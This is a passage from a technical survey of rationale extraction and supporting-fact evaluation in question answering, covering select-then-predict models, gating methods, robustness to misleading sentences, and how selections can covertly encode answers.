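The labels barely changed the one-step model's accuracy on the ordinary test but raised it by 7 points on the decoys. Labels that train only a side task can therefore still change how a model answers, because they change the layers that the side task shares with the answering part. But the labels made the two-step model slightly worse on the decoys. When the models were trained with decoys, the labels helped both, perhaps because the shortcut no longer worked and the first step had become useful. Agreement scores alone would not have been enough to tell which models the labels had made more robust. A later paper, *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021), aimed decoys at individual reasoning steps and also found that three models performed poorly.

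A model can even find the supporting facts without connecting them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, call this disconnected reasoning and test for it by splitting the facts between runs. On the football story, the test would run a model once without sentence 1 and once without sentence 3. If the model selects sentence 3 in the first run and sentence 1 in the second, the combined selection matches the labels perfectly, although the model never saw the two sentences together. The test also keeps the more confident of the two runs' answers.

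They trained XLNet, a large language model of the time, on such split examples from HotpotQA. Its combined selections reached an F1 of 91.2 for paragraphs and 75.7 for sentences. A model can therefore agree closely with the supporting facts without using one fact to find the other, let alone using both in its answer. When XLNet was trained on the ordinary data, they attributed only 17.5 of its 71.9 points of answer F1 to combining facts, about the same as for a much simpler recurrent network.

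The figure of 17.5 may be too low. A model that normally combines both facts might still make a good guess when one is missing, just as the digit-counting network of De Cao and colleagues kept its answer when only one digit was left. Trivedi and colleagues also acknowledge that the test unfairly penalises a model that has already learned the missing fact. The result for selection is more secure because it directly shows that a model can match many labels this way.

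### Language models that already know the answer

Knowledge from training is a bigger complication for recent language models. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an automatic rater to identify questions whose accompanying text did not contain enough information to answer them. Leading 2024 models answered 35% to 62% of these correctly. Joren and colleagues think memory explains most of this, but some answers were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, and others combined a partial clue in the text with something the model knew. In the last case, the model still relies on the text.

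*Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) controls for memory by asking the model about the first step on its own, then removes the document needed for that step. When the model did not know the missing fact, accuracy generally fell on two-step questions, as we would expect if it had been relying on the document. The drop was smaller for longer questions, and fine-tuned models became more accurate on four-step questions. The models evidently did not need the document on those questions, yet reporting it as a supporting fact would still match the labels.

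A model's answer can also depend heavily on text that no supporting-fact label covers. An experiment in *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) added up to eight non-supporting paragraphs to the two supporting passages of HotpotQA questions. With all eight added, an edit inside the model raised accuracy by 20 to 34 percentage points across four language models.

A language model's citations pose the same problem as the labelled facts, because a document can support a statement without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document did both. They tested Command R+, a model designed to cite retrieved documents. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them without context to other documents, and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document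 in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was one that the model had rated relevant but not cited.

This suggests that the model often settles on an answer first and then looks for matching words. Wallat and colleagues recognise that this doesn't prove the original citations were unfaithful, because the added phrase may also have changed how the model produced its answer. But *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a part of the language model Llama-3-8B that indicates where in the text an answer came from, and this part still pointed into the text when the model answered from memory.

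A model's answers can also improve without its reports of supporting facts improving. *Compiled Memory* (2026) describes a system that refines the instructions given to GPT-4o. When an early version learned only from how answers were derived, answer F1 on HotpotQA rose but supporting-fact F1 fell.

### Checking an answer

Supporting facts can also help people decide whether an answer is correct. Schuff and colleagues tested this with 40 people. Each person judged 25 answers, shown with the selected sentences, from one of four sources: the original model, the select-and-forget model, the model with the coupling term, or the human annotations. Compared with the original model, the share of correct judgements was 9.2% higher for the select-and-forget model and 10.8% higher for the model with the coupling term. People also accepted wrong answers less often, by 9.3% and 6.4% respectively.

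Some of this may be due to general distrust, since someone who rejected every answer would never accept a wrong one. People underestimated the select-and-forget model's accuracy by 6.4%. The coupling term also led the model to select more sentences, which gave people more text to check.

Schuff and colleagues conclude that FARM and LocA predict human performance better than F1 does. People accepted fewer wrong answers from models with higher FARM and LocA scores, but more from models with higher answer F1. But this comparison covers only three models, which can be ranked in six orders, so two unrelated scores have a one-in-six chance of ranking them identically and the same chance of ranking them in reverse. With 19 scores and 10 measures of human performance, many identical or reversed rankings could arise by chance.

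*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, supports part of the conclusion. In it, 75 crowd workers rated ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones. Most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. LocA correlated with people's ratings of the explanations, but the leaderboard's joint F1 did not. The study did not test FARM, which requires rerunning the models.

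The 2022 paper assumes that the explanations are faithful and evaluates only how good they seem to people. Neither study measured whether the models had used the sentences.

Whether the model used the supporting facts may not matter for checking a single answer. To verify the figure of 900,000 km², a user needs the sentence about Ghanzi and the sentence about the Kalahari either way, and a separate program could find both after the model had answered. But the user can't learn from the two sentences whether the model would give a different area if the text placed Ghanzi in another desert. To find that out, someone has to change the sentence about Ghanzi and run the model again.

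## What do hard gates gain and cost?

Schuff and colleagues' select-and-forget model lost almost 4 points of answer F1 in return for answering only from the facts it selected. Most research on this exchange uses select-then-predict models, in which one network chooses part of the text with hard gates and a second network answers from that part alone. The gain is a firm limit on what the second network can have used, because it never reads a removed sentence. (The first network still reads everything, so its choices can carry hints about the text it removed, which the next section takes up.)

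### A selector and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the model that most later work starts from. Its selector reads the text in both directions and computes a probability for each word. It then draws a mask z, a list of 0s and 1s, from those probabilities, and the predictor receives only the words with a 1. The task is to predict a rating y between 0 and 1 from a review. If ŷ is the prediction, the cost is:

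cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁·Σzₜ + λ₂·Σ|zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The second term counts the selected words. The third counts the switches between selected and unselected neighbours, so it pushes the selector towards whole phrases. The selector is trained without labels showing which words to choose.

The third term suits reviews better than stories. Suppose a selector gates whole sentences in the football story, with λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.2 (Lei and colleagues also made λ₂ twice λ₁ for their reviews). Keeping sentences 1 and 3 gives a penalty of 0.6, with 0.2 for length and 0.4 for the two switches. Keeping all three gives a penalty of only 0.3, even though Mary's sentence is irrelevant. At this ratio, filling any gap of up to three sentences between selected sentences gives a lower penalty than leaving the gap.

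Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews, about 1,000 of which had labels showing which sentences describe the beer's appearance, smell or feel in the mouth. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in the right sentences. For the words an attention model weighted most heavily, the figure was 80.6%. These figures measure only precision, so a selector that kept a single word from the right sentence would score 100%. Predictions from the selected words were nearly as accurate as those from the full text.

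A second test measured how highly a search ranked the right questions when looking for similar ones on a technical forum. Searching with the selected words scored 55.6, compared with 53.0 for the full body of each question. The selector could also take words from the question's title, and titles alone scored 60.0. Without a comparison that uses title and body together, the improvement could come from the titles.

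### Why a choice of 0 or 1 blocks the gradient

A tiny change in the probabilities almost never changes the draw of a 0 or 1, so gradient descent gets no signal through the draw. The memory network has the same problem when it picks the top-scoring sentence. The average loss over all possible masks does change smoothly, but computing it directly means evaluating all 2ⁿ masks for a text of n words, which is more than 10⁴³ for a review of average length.

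Lei and colleagues estimate the slope of this average from a few draws, using a method called REINFORCE. It relies on the identity:

slope of the average cost = average of [cost of the draw × slope of ln p(draw)]

For a single gate with probability p = σ(a), the slope of ln p(draw) with respect to the score a is 1 − p after an open draw and −p after a closed one. Suppose the loss is 0.15 when the gate is open and the model keeps John's move, and 1.79 when the gate is closed and the model has to guess. With p = 0.5, multiplying the loss by the slope gives a gradient estimate of 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for the open draw and 1.79 × (−0.5) = −0.895 for the closed one. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this estimate from the score, so the open draw slightly lowers the score even though it led to the right answer. The two estimates average −0.41, so the score rises on average, as it should.

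With more gates, the estimates get noisier because all the gates in a draw share one loss. If the selector keeps Mary's sentence and drops John's, the wrong answer lowers the score of Mary's gate too. Subtracting the average loss first, here 0.97, can reduce this noise, and both draws then give an estimate of −0.41.

A second method replaces the yes-or-no draw with one that can also land in between. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, draw a number k between 0 and 1, stretch the range at both ends and cut off whatever falls outside:

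t = −0.1 + 1.2k, and then z = min(1, max(0, t))

A k of 0.05 gives a gate of exactly 0, a k of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a k of 0.95 gives exactly 1. The selector controls two numbers that set how likely each k is. Bastings and colleagues call the resulting distribution of gates HardKuma. At one setting the paper illustrates, the gate is exactly 0 in about 16% of draws and exactly 1 in about 21%. The gradient can pass through draws that land in between. The chance of an exact 0 also has a simple formula, so training can directly penalise the expected number of words kept, as Louizos and colleagues did for weights.

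Even after training, HardKuma gates are sometimes soft, with values between 0 and 1. The model sets each word's gate to 0 or 1, whichever is more likely, unless a value between them is more likely than either. In that case, it uses an average value from that range.

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, avoid random draws altogether. Their selector gives each word or sentence a score s and solves a small optimisation problem. Leaving out an extra reward for selecting neighbours, the problem is to maximise

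Σsᵢzᵢ − ½Σzᵢ², with every zᵢ between 0 and 1 and Σzᵢ ≤ B

where B is the budget. The solution subtracts the same amount from every score, just enough to meet the budget, and cuts off the results at 0 and 1. With a budget of 2, scores of 1.6, 0.3 and 1.4 for the football story give gates of 1, 0 and 1. Scores of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.9 give gates of 1, 0.2 and 0.8. The gates follow the scores without jumps, so gradients can pass. But in the second case all three sentences get through at least partly, although the budget was 2.

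### The same training, different selections

Guerreiro and Martins trained each kind of model five times from different random starting points. The table gives the average result, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The first two columns are F1 scores for predicting sentiment, and the third is the F1 score of the selected words against human labels.

| Method | Film reviews | Hotel reviews | Match with labels, beer reviews |
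|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) |
| REINFORCE, average cost subtracted | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) | 0.56 (0.34–0.64) | 0.17 (0.14–0.19) |
| HardKuma | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 (0.79–0.81) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) |

The REINFORCE models tended to select either every word or none, so Guerreiro and Martins had them keep a fixed number of top-scoring words at test time. That may have made the models look worse than they would with more tuning.

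On beer reviews, HardKuma's five runs ranged from matching the labels very well to not matching them at all, because some runs learned to select no text. Yet the prediction error stayed between 0.016 and 0.020 in all five, compared with an average of 0.017 for SPECTRA. A model that read practically nothing was therefore almost as accurate as one that chose sensible phrases, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

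Conversely, a model can make similar selections and give very different answers. In another experiment, Guerreiro and Martins trained a model to link words in two sentences and judge whether the first sentence implies the second. They tested it on pairs that share many words, where a model that relies on overlap will wrongly predict an implication. On the pairs with no implication, it was right about 1% of the time or less. After they added 30,000 examples of this kind to the training data, it was right almost every time. The links it selected looked much the same before and after, so the added training changed how the model used them.

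### Setting the share of text to keep

A fixed λ gives little control over how much text a model selects. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) add a threshold to the length penalty, as Ke and colleagues did. Bastings and colleagues instead adjust λ during training until the expected share of text selected reaches a target.

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, derive a penalty from the information bottleneck. This is the principle that a summary Z of an input X should carry as little information about X as possible while still predicting the answer Y. Their selector gates whole sentences, and the training loss is:

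average of −ln q(y | selected sentences) + β·Σ KL(θⱼ, π)

Here q is the probability the predictor gives the correct answer, θⱼ is the probability of keeping sentence j, and π is the target share. The KL divergence measures how far θ is from π:

KL(θ, π) = θ·ln(θ/π) + (1 − θ)·ln((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

For a target of 20%, the penalty on one sentence is:

| Probability of keeping the sentence | Penalty |
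|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.61 |

This penalty is lowest when every sentence has the same 20% chance of being kept, whatever it contains, whereas Raiman and Sidor's is lowest when every gate is shut. In a story of ten sentences, a selector that always keeps the two supporting facts and drops the rest has the right average, but its penalty is about 5.0. An even guess on a yes/no question has a loss of only 0.69. At the paper's setting of β = 1, a penalty summed over sentences would therefore keep the selector from ever becoming that certain, and its probabilities would differ only moderately between sentences.

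The sentence ranking can still be good, and only the ranking matters at test time, when the model keeps the top-scoring share π of sentences and removes the rest. During training, the gates take random values between 0 and 1, so they are soft and become hard only at test time.

The penalty comes close to its targets. On MultiRC, a dataset of questions about short passages, the target was 25% of the sentences, and the selector kept 26% on average. With the thresholded length penalty, it kept 11%. On another dataset, where the target was 20%, it kept 22% with the first penalty and 4% with the thresholded one. A thresholded penalty is zero below its limit, so it doesn't push the share back up when it falls too low. When Paranjape and colleagues let the model with the thresholded penalty learn its own limit, the limit rose until the model kept 98% or more of the text.

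### The cost in accuracy

Paranjape and colleagues compared the selector with a full-text model of the same type. In FEVER, the model decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim, and in the film-review task, it decides whether a review is positive or negative. The last column is for a model trained and tested only on the sentences or phrases people had marked. The scores are F1 in percent.

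| Task | Share kept | Full text | Selector | Selector, labels on 25% of examples | Human selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 76.6 |
| Film reviews | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 97.0 |

Without labels, selection lowered scores by 5 to 7 points. Yet using the human selections instead of the full text raised scores on all three tasks, by almost 10 points on MultiRC. Removing text can therefore help, and the loss comes from removing the wrong text. Labels for a quarter of the training examples recovered nearly all of the loss on FEVER and MultiRC, but not on the film reviews.

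Keeping more text on FEVER raised accuracy and lowered agreement with the short human selections. Bastings and colleagues found a similar trade-off on sentences from film reviews. Using about 40% of the words, their model got 45.8% of the five-way ratings right, compared with 47.4% when using the full text and 42.2% for a REINFORCE model. Most of the words their model dropped were neutral.

Paranjape and colleagues also suggest that penalties help a model generalise, because a selector trained without one did worse (82.8 on FEVER). But they limited every model to the same share of the text at test time. A model trained without a penalty had little training on short selections, which could explain its lower score even if penalties don't help generalisation.

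Selection does make some errors easier to understand. One film review praised the original *Babe* at length before panning its sequel, and the selector kept the praise. The predictor classified the review as positive, and a reader can tell why from the selected sentences.

### Question answering on SQuAD and MultiRC

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, trained both the information-bottleneck selector and SPECTRA to choose sentences for question answering. They built the selector and the predictor from separate copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, so selection required two networks, while the full-text model needed one. In SQuAD, where the answer is a span of words in a Wikipedia paragraph, the selectors kept 70% of the sentences. In MultiRC, where the model judges whether a proposed answer is true, they kept 20%.

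The table gives F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for MultiRC. The "attacked" columns show the scores after Chen and colleagues added a misleading sentence to each text.

| Model | SQuAD | SQuAD, attacked | MultiRC | MultiRC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.2 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 63.0 |
| Full text, labels as a side task | 87.0 | 57.3 | 71.5 | 64.0 |
| Bottleneck selector | 77.1 | 56.5 | 65.4 | 63.6 |
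| SPECTRA | 65.5 | 45.5 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Bottleneck selector with labels | 86.5 | 56.5 | 68.7 | 63.7 |

On the original SQuAD texts, the two selectors without labels lost 10 and 22 points, even though they removed less than a third of the sentences. On MultiRC, they lost 5 and 7 points. The full-text model scored 15.9 points above the 54.8% that comes from always giving the more common answer, so the selectors lost a third or more of the gain from reading the text.

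Agreement with the labels explains most of the loss on SQuAD, where the labelled sentence is the one that contains the answer. Agreement was 86.2 for the bottleneck selector, 67.1 for SPECTRA and 99.5 for the selector trained on labels. Chen and colleagues describe these figures as F1, but they look like recall. In a paragraph of five sentences, only one of which is labelled, a selector that keeps three or four can't score above 50 on F1.

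If these figures are recall, the bottleneck selector removed the answer sentence about 14% of the time. A predictor that matched the full-text model when the answer sentence was kept, and failed whenever it was removed, would score 0.862 × 87.2 ≈ 75, close to the actual 77.1. The same calculation for the selector with labels gives 86.8, close to the actual 86.5. SPECTRA's recall of 67.1 would be no better than chance, since picking 70% of the sentences at random keeps the answer sentence about 70% of the time.

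On MultiRC, labels raised the bottleneck selector's agreement from 15.8 to 36.1. The full-text model that predicted the labels as a side task had the highest agreement, 50.0. Like Yang and colleagues' HotpotQA model, it answers from the whole text regardless of which labels it predicts.

### A misleading sentence

A selector might protect the predictor by removing text designed to mislead it. One attack on SQuAD passages adds a sentence that resembles the question but concerns something else, so the correct answer stays the same. For the question "Where did Super Bowl 50 take place?", the attack adds "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago."

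Chen and colleagues conclude that selection shows promise for robustness, because the selectors without labels lost less under attack than the full-text model in most of their tests. On MultiRC, these selectors lost 1.8 and 0.5 points, while the full-text model lost 7.7. But the selectors also started lower, and all five models ended up between 63% and 64%. On SQuAD, the full-text model was still the most accurate under attack.

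Labels made the selector more vulnerable to attack. On MultiRC, the bottleneck selector picked the misleading sentence 35.8% of the time without labels and 58.7% with them. A random 20% of the sentences would include it about 20% of the time, so both selectors picked it more often than chance. The misleading sentence shares words with the question, as supporting facts often do, so a selector that relies on shared words will also pick more attack sentences. Because the selection has a fixed size, each attack sentence picked also leaves less room for others. Under attack, agreement for the selector with labels fell from 36.1 to 22.7.

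A breakdown of the FEVER results with the misleading sentence at the start of the passage shows what the selectors kept and how often the answer was correct in each case.

| Kept by the selector | Without labels: share of cases | Accuracy | With labels: share of cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and misleading sentence | 34% | 83.3 | 77% | 85.5 |
| Evidence only | 32% | 91.1 | 11% | 92.4 |
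| Misleading sentence only | 22% | 73.6 | 12% | 74.1 |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7 | 0% | 68.0 |

With labels, the selector kept the evidence in 88% of cases, up from 66%, but it also kept the misleading sentence in 89%, up from 56%. An agreement score on ordinary texts would show only the first increase. The predictor was also often right without the labelled evidence. With neither sentence, the model without labels still got 77.7% of its answers right, compared with about 51% for always giving the more common answer.

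The position of the misleading sentence also mattered. The bottleneck selector's F1 fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came at the end of a SQuAD paragraph, and to 40.9 when a similar one came at the start. The selector had apparently learned to favor early sentences.

Selection can even make a model more vulnerable to irrelevant added text. Chen and colleagues added sentences such as "My car is very filthy" to positive hotel reviews. Accuracy fell by 20 points for the full-text model, but by 35 for the bottleneck selector and 43 for SPECTRA. These selectors choose single words, and the bottleneck selector kept "dirty" or "clean" from such sentences 98.5% of the time. A predictor that receives "dirty" without "my car" lacks the context showing that the word does not describe the hotel.

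Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and trained the selector to leave them out. On FEVER, the selector with labels then kept the misleading sentence in about 30% of cases instead of 88%, and it kept the evidence as often as before. The random sentences were unrelated to the claims, so the selector had not simply learned to recognise this attack. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, point out that most studies try to improve the selections and ignore how well they withstand attacks.

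### Answering from the full text again

More recent work tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by letting the predictor read the whole input. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) list problems with training two networks together, including interlocking, where each network adapts to the other's early mistakes. If an untrained selector happens to keep Mary's sentence in most football stories, the predictor learns to answer from sentences like hers. Keeping John's sentence instead may then not improve the answers at first, so training does little to change what the selector keeps.

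Their own model is a single network that classifies the full text and also gives every word a gate between 0 and 1 for each possible class. During training, they also feed the network two altered copies of the text. The first fades the words with low gates towards a blank, and the second fades the words with high gates. They train the gates so that the network still finds the correct class in the first copy but not in the second. The network doesn't learn to classify the altered copies, so its ordinary classification should not suffer.

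Brinner and Zarrieß tested the new model on classifying 954 scientific abstracts about invasive species by the hypothesis they address. An ordinary classifier scored an F1 of 0.776 and the new model 0.777. A select-then-predict model in the style of Lei and colleagues scored 0.753, and later variants scored between 0.618 and 0.703. On film reviews, the new model scored 0.975, the ordinary classifier 0.965 and the older designs between 0.930 and 0.955. They attribute the new model's small advantage over the ordinary classifier to chance.

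The new model recovers accuracy but loses the guarantee. Its classifier reads every word, so a low gate no longer means that it answered without that word. In tests on the abstracts, removing the words with the highest gates lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.37 for the model in the style of Lei and colleagues. But the new model did worse when it had to classify from those words alone. The probability of the correct class fell by 0.09, whereas it rose by 0.05 for the older model. The 0.70 drop is also less impressive because training had rewarded the gates for almost exactly that effect, making the correct class less probable when the selected words are removed.

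## Can information get past a closed gate?

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor never receives the removed text, but the selector's choice of sentences may still reveal something about that text. In other designs, later weights can magnify what a nearly closed gate lets through, the vector behind an open gate may also contain information from other sentences, and a network can detect the gap left by a blanked-out sentence.

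### Small gates and large weights

Raiman and Sidor's LSTM multiplies the gated input g·x by a matrix of input weights before using it in the rest of the network. A gate of 0.09 with a weight of 20 multiplies the input by 1.8, as does a gate of 0.9 with a weight of 2. The sentence "John went to the garden" can therefore influence the answer as much with a gate of 0.09 as with a gate of 0.9.

A sparsity penalty encourages a model to shrink its gates and compensate with larger input weights. Suppose the gates on the football story are 0.9, 0.02 and 0.8, and the penalty is their sum multiplied by λ. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.172. If training makes every gate ten times smaller and every input weight ten times larger, the answers don't change, but the penalty falls to 0.017.

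Weight decay, a term in the loss that grows with the squares of the weights, discourages shrinking the gates and enlarging the weights to compensate. Making the weights ten times larger makes this term 100 times larger. If it starts at 0.002, it rises to 0.2, which outweighs the 0.155 reduction in the gate penalty. A smaller change would still reduce the total, which is lowest when the gates are 3.5 times smaller and the weights 3.5 times larger, at about 0.07 instead of 0.17. Raiman and Sidor list dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and early stopping among their settings, but not weight decay.

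The shape of the sigmoid also makes it hard to shrink all gates by the same factor. To reduce the gate on John's sentence from 0.9 to 0.09, the network has to lower that gate's score by about 4.5. Lowering the score of the gate on Mary's sentence by the same amount reduces that gate from 0.02 to about 0.0002. John's gate shrinks by a factor of 10 and Mary's by a factor of about 90, though John's is still larger.

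Rescaling therefore makes the gates' absolute values less reliable than their ranking. The same input weights apply to every sentence, so larger weights magnify Mary's sentence as much as John's. But a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 becomes meaningless, as do comparisons of gate values between networks trained with different penalties.

The ranking can also fail if the input vectors differ in magnitude. If the entries in the vector for "football" are ten times larger than those for "the", "football" has the same influence with a gate ten times smaller. This matters for Raiman and Sidor's word gates, the ones they penalised on bAbI. Their fact gates are safer because fact vectors are LSTM outputs, with entries between −1 and 1.

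A gate on the update, like the one in the dynamic memory network, limits a sentence's effect more directly. The entries of a GRU's state lie between −1 and 1, so with a gate of 0.09, a sentence can't change any entry by more than 0.18, however large the GRU's weights are. Later layers can magnify that change, but they also magnify everything else in the same entries. Kumar and colleagues also use weight decay, and their labels push the gates on supporting facts towards 1, so little in training would shrink those gates. Hard gates rule out rescaling completely, because a closed one is exactly zero, which no weight can magnify.

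### Other sentences behind an open gate

In the dynamic memory network, information can get past a closed gate in a different way, which exact zeros would not prevent. The gates act on vectors from a GRU that reads the whole story in order, so the vector for sentence 3 can include information from earlier sentences and represent the fact that John went to the garden with the football.

Suppose the gates on the football story are exactly 0, 0 and 1. These values suggest that the network used only John's move to the garden. To check, we could change sentence 1 to "Mary picked up the football" while holding the gates fixed, since the new sentence could change them too. If the answer changes from "garden" to "kitchen", information from sentences 1 and 2 must have come through sentence 3's vector.

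The same problem affects any model that gates vectors after the sentences have exchanged information. This includes DMN+ and Schuff and colleagues' select-and-forget model, even though the latter uses hard gates.

Raiman and Sidor avoid this leak between facts by encoding each fact separately, as memory networks also do. The vector for "John went to the garden" then depends only on those five words, so any information about who has the football has to come from sentence 1.

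Encoding each sentence separately makes some stories harder. One bAbI story begins, "Daniel and Sandra journeyed to the office. Then they went to the garden." The second sentence alone does not identify "they", so the network has to let both sentences through and combine them later. Separate vectors also lose the order of the sentences, and Kumar and colleagues point out that memory networks need an extra feature to record it.

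### An answer encoded in the selection

A selector that reads the whole story can work out the answer and encode it in its choice of sentences. In a story of 15 sentences, it could keep only the first sentence when the answer is "garden", only the second when it is "kitchen", and so on. A predictor trained alongside it could learn this code and ignore the sentence's content. Yu, Chang and colleagues call this degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). In their example, the selector keeps only the first word of a text for one class and only the last word for the other.

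*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that such a code can be the best solution to the training problem. The proof assumes that the text fully determines the answer, that there are at least as many gates as there are possible answers, and that the penalty grows with the number of open gates. The best selector then opens at most one gate. It works out the answer from the full text and opens the gate assigned to that answer, and the predictor infers the answer from which gate is open. This is optimal because no other selection can give more accurate answers, and opening more gates would increase the penalty.

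A typical bAbI story has about 15 sentences and six places, so it meets the condition on gates. The football story has only three sentences, but their gates allow eight patterns of open and closed, which is enough to encode six places. The sparsity penalty is 2λ for selecting the two supporting facts and λ for a code that opens one gate, so it favours the code. If the text doesn't fully determine the answer, different patterns can also stand for different probabilities.

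The proof concerns the best possible solution, which training may not find. Jethani and colleagues tested whether it does by training several methods on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. L2X and INVASE are earlier methods that train a selector and a predictor together. L2X kept one of the 784 pixels in each image, and its predictor identified the digit 96% of the time. A single pixel's brightness can't identify a digit that reliably, so the pixel's position must have encoded the digit.

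To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, which trains a separate predictor on images in which each pixel has an even chance of being hidden. Because the pattern of hidden pixels is random, this predictor can't learn to associate it with a digit. They then test it on the pixels a selector chose. Their own method, REAL-X, uses random hiding to train its predictor from the start. BASE-X is a comparison method with the same optimisation but joint training. The table gives accuracy in percent. A predictor that sees the whole image scores 97.8%.

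| Method | Its own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's accuracy falls to about 10%, the level expected from guessing. The size of the drop is hard to interpret, because EVAL-X is trained on images with about 392 visible pixels and almost never on images with only one. The same doubt applies to any selection much smaller or larger than half the image.

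There is also some evidence from text. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trained a network to guess a select-then-predict model's decision from its mask, without any words. For the model of Lei and colleagues, the network was correct 69.1% of the time on film reviews (chance is 50%) and 41.4% of the time on news articles with four topics (chance is 25%).

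Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the pattern. A mask has one entry per word, so it reveals how long the text is, and articles on some topics may be longer than others. A network that received only the length of each news article and counts of its capital letters and some punctuation marks also guessed 41.4% of the decisions correctly. It guessed between 43.3% and 47.7%, depending on the model, when it received the same counts for the selected words. The increase is small, but it suggests that selection can make these incidental features more informative.

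Yu and colleagues found a possible code when they limited Lei and colleagues' model to short selections from beer reviews. The model tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most reviews of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, so the selector could nearly always pick a colour word, using some colours for good ratings and others for bad ones. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for the full text. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to a code that worked on the training reviews but not on new ones. However, colour may also be a real but weak clue to the rating, and a model that relied on it would lose accuracy too.

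### Leaving out the sentence that decides

A selector can also leave out an important sentence without using an arbitrary code. In the football story, sentence 1 determines whose location matters. A selector could keep only the move made by whoever has the football. It would then keep "John went to the garden", and the predictor could answer "garden". If Mary had picked up the football, the selector would keep "Mary went to the kitchen", and the predictor would answer "kitchen". The answer depends on sentence 1 in both cases, even though its gate is always closed.

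Jethani and colleagues call an input like sentence 1 a control-flow feature, because it determines which other inputs matter. They prove that if each branch depends on a different set of inputs, the best solution under a sparsity penalty leaves out the control-flow feature. Their medical example is a blood test for heart injury, which may determine whether a patient's heart scan or chest X-ray is more useful for predicting death. A selector could choose the more useful image and leave out the blood test.

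Supporting-fact labels would push the gate on sentence 1 open, but they would not make the predictor use that sentence. The predictor could still get the answer from sentence 3 and the absence of sentence 2.

The answer is "garden" in only some of the stories that contain "John went to the garden", but in all of the stories where the selector keeps that sentence and nothing else. The selector's choice therefore adds information that the sentence's words don't contain. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines this leak, which it calls encoding, by the extra predictive power a selection has beyond the selected values. It identifies that power by a conditional dependence, which in the example means that the answer still depends on what the selector chose once we know the words it kept.

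The blank left by a removed sentence can also act as a code. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies switch features, which matter only through the category their value falls into. Suppose sentence 1 names either John or Mary as the person who picked up the football. The selector could keep the sentence when it names Mary and remove it when it names John. The predictor would then learn that a blank means John, and could identify who has the football in every story.

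This code lowers the penalty compared with always keeping sentence 1, and it makes no answer worse. Ellinson and colleagues prove that a selector can remove a switch feature this way at least as often as the feature's most common category occurs. If John has the football in 70% of stories, the selector can close the gate on sentence 1 in 70% of them without reducing accuracy. Unlike the results of Jethani and colleagues, the proof does not limit the number of possible answers or require the two branches to use different inputs.

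The tests used artificial data in which the sign of one number, the switch, determines which of the others affect the answer. Positive and negative signs are equally common, so a selector using the code would keep the switch half the time. INVASE selected it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. The switch accounted for nearly all the important inputs that INVASE missed. Across the three tests, INVASE found 83% to 90% of the important inputs before the correction for the switch and at least 99.8% after it.

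The code can leave out the switch even more often. In one set of runs with slightly correlated inputs, INVASE selected the switch only 6% of the time. Ellinson and colleagues point out that their proof gives a rate that a selector can reach, not a limit, so a different code may leave out the switch more often.

### A blank is still a signal

A zero can stand for John because the predictor can distinguish it from an ordinary input. Any fixed replacement has the same problem. For example, the average of all sentence vectors would stand for John just as well, because a real sentence would almost never have exactly that vector.

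Raiman and Sidor's LSTM also takes a step for every blank, so it can count the sentences it skips. An update gate of exactly 0 would prevent this counting.

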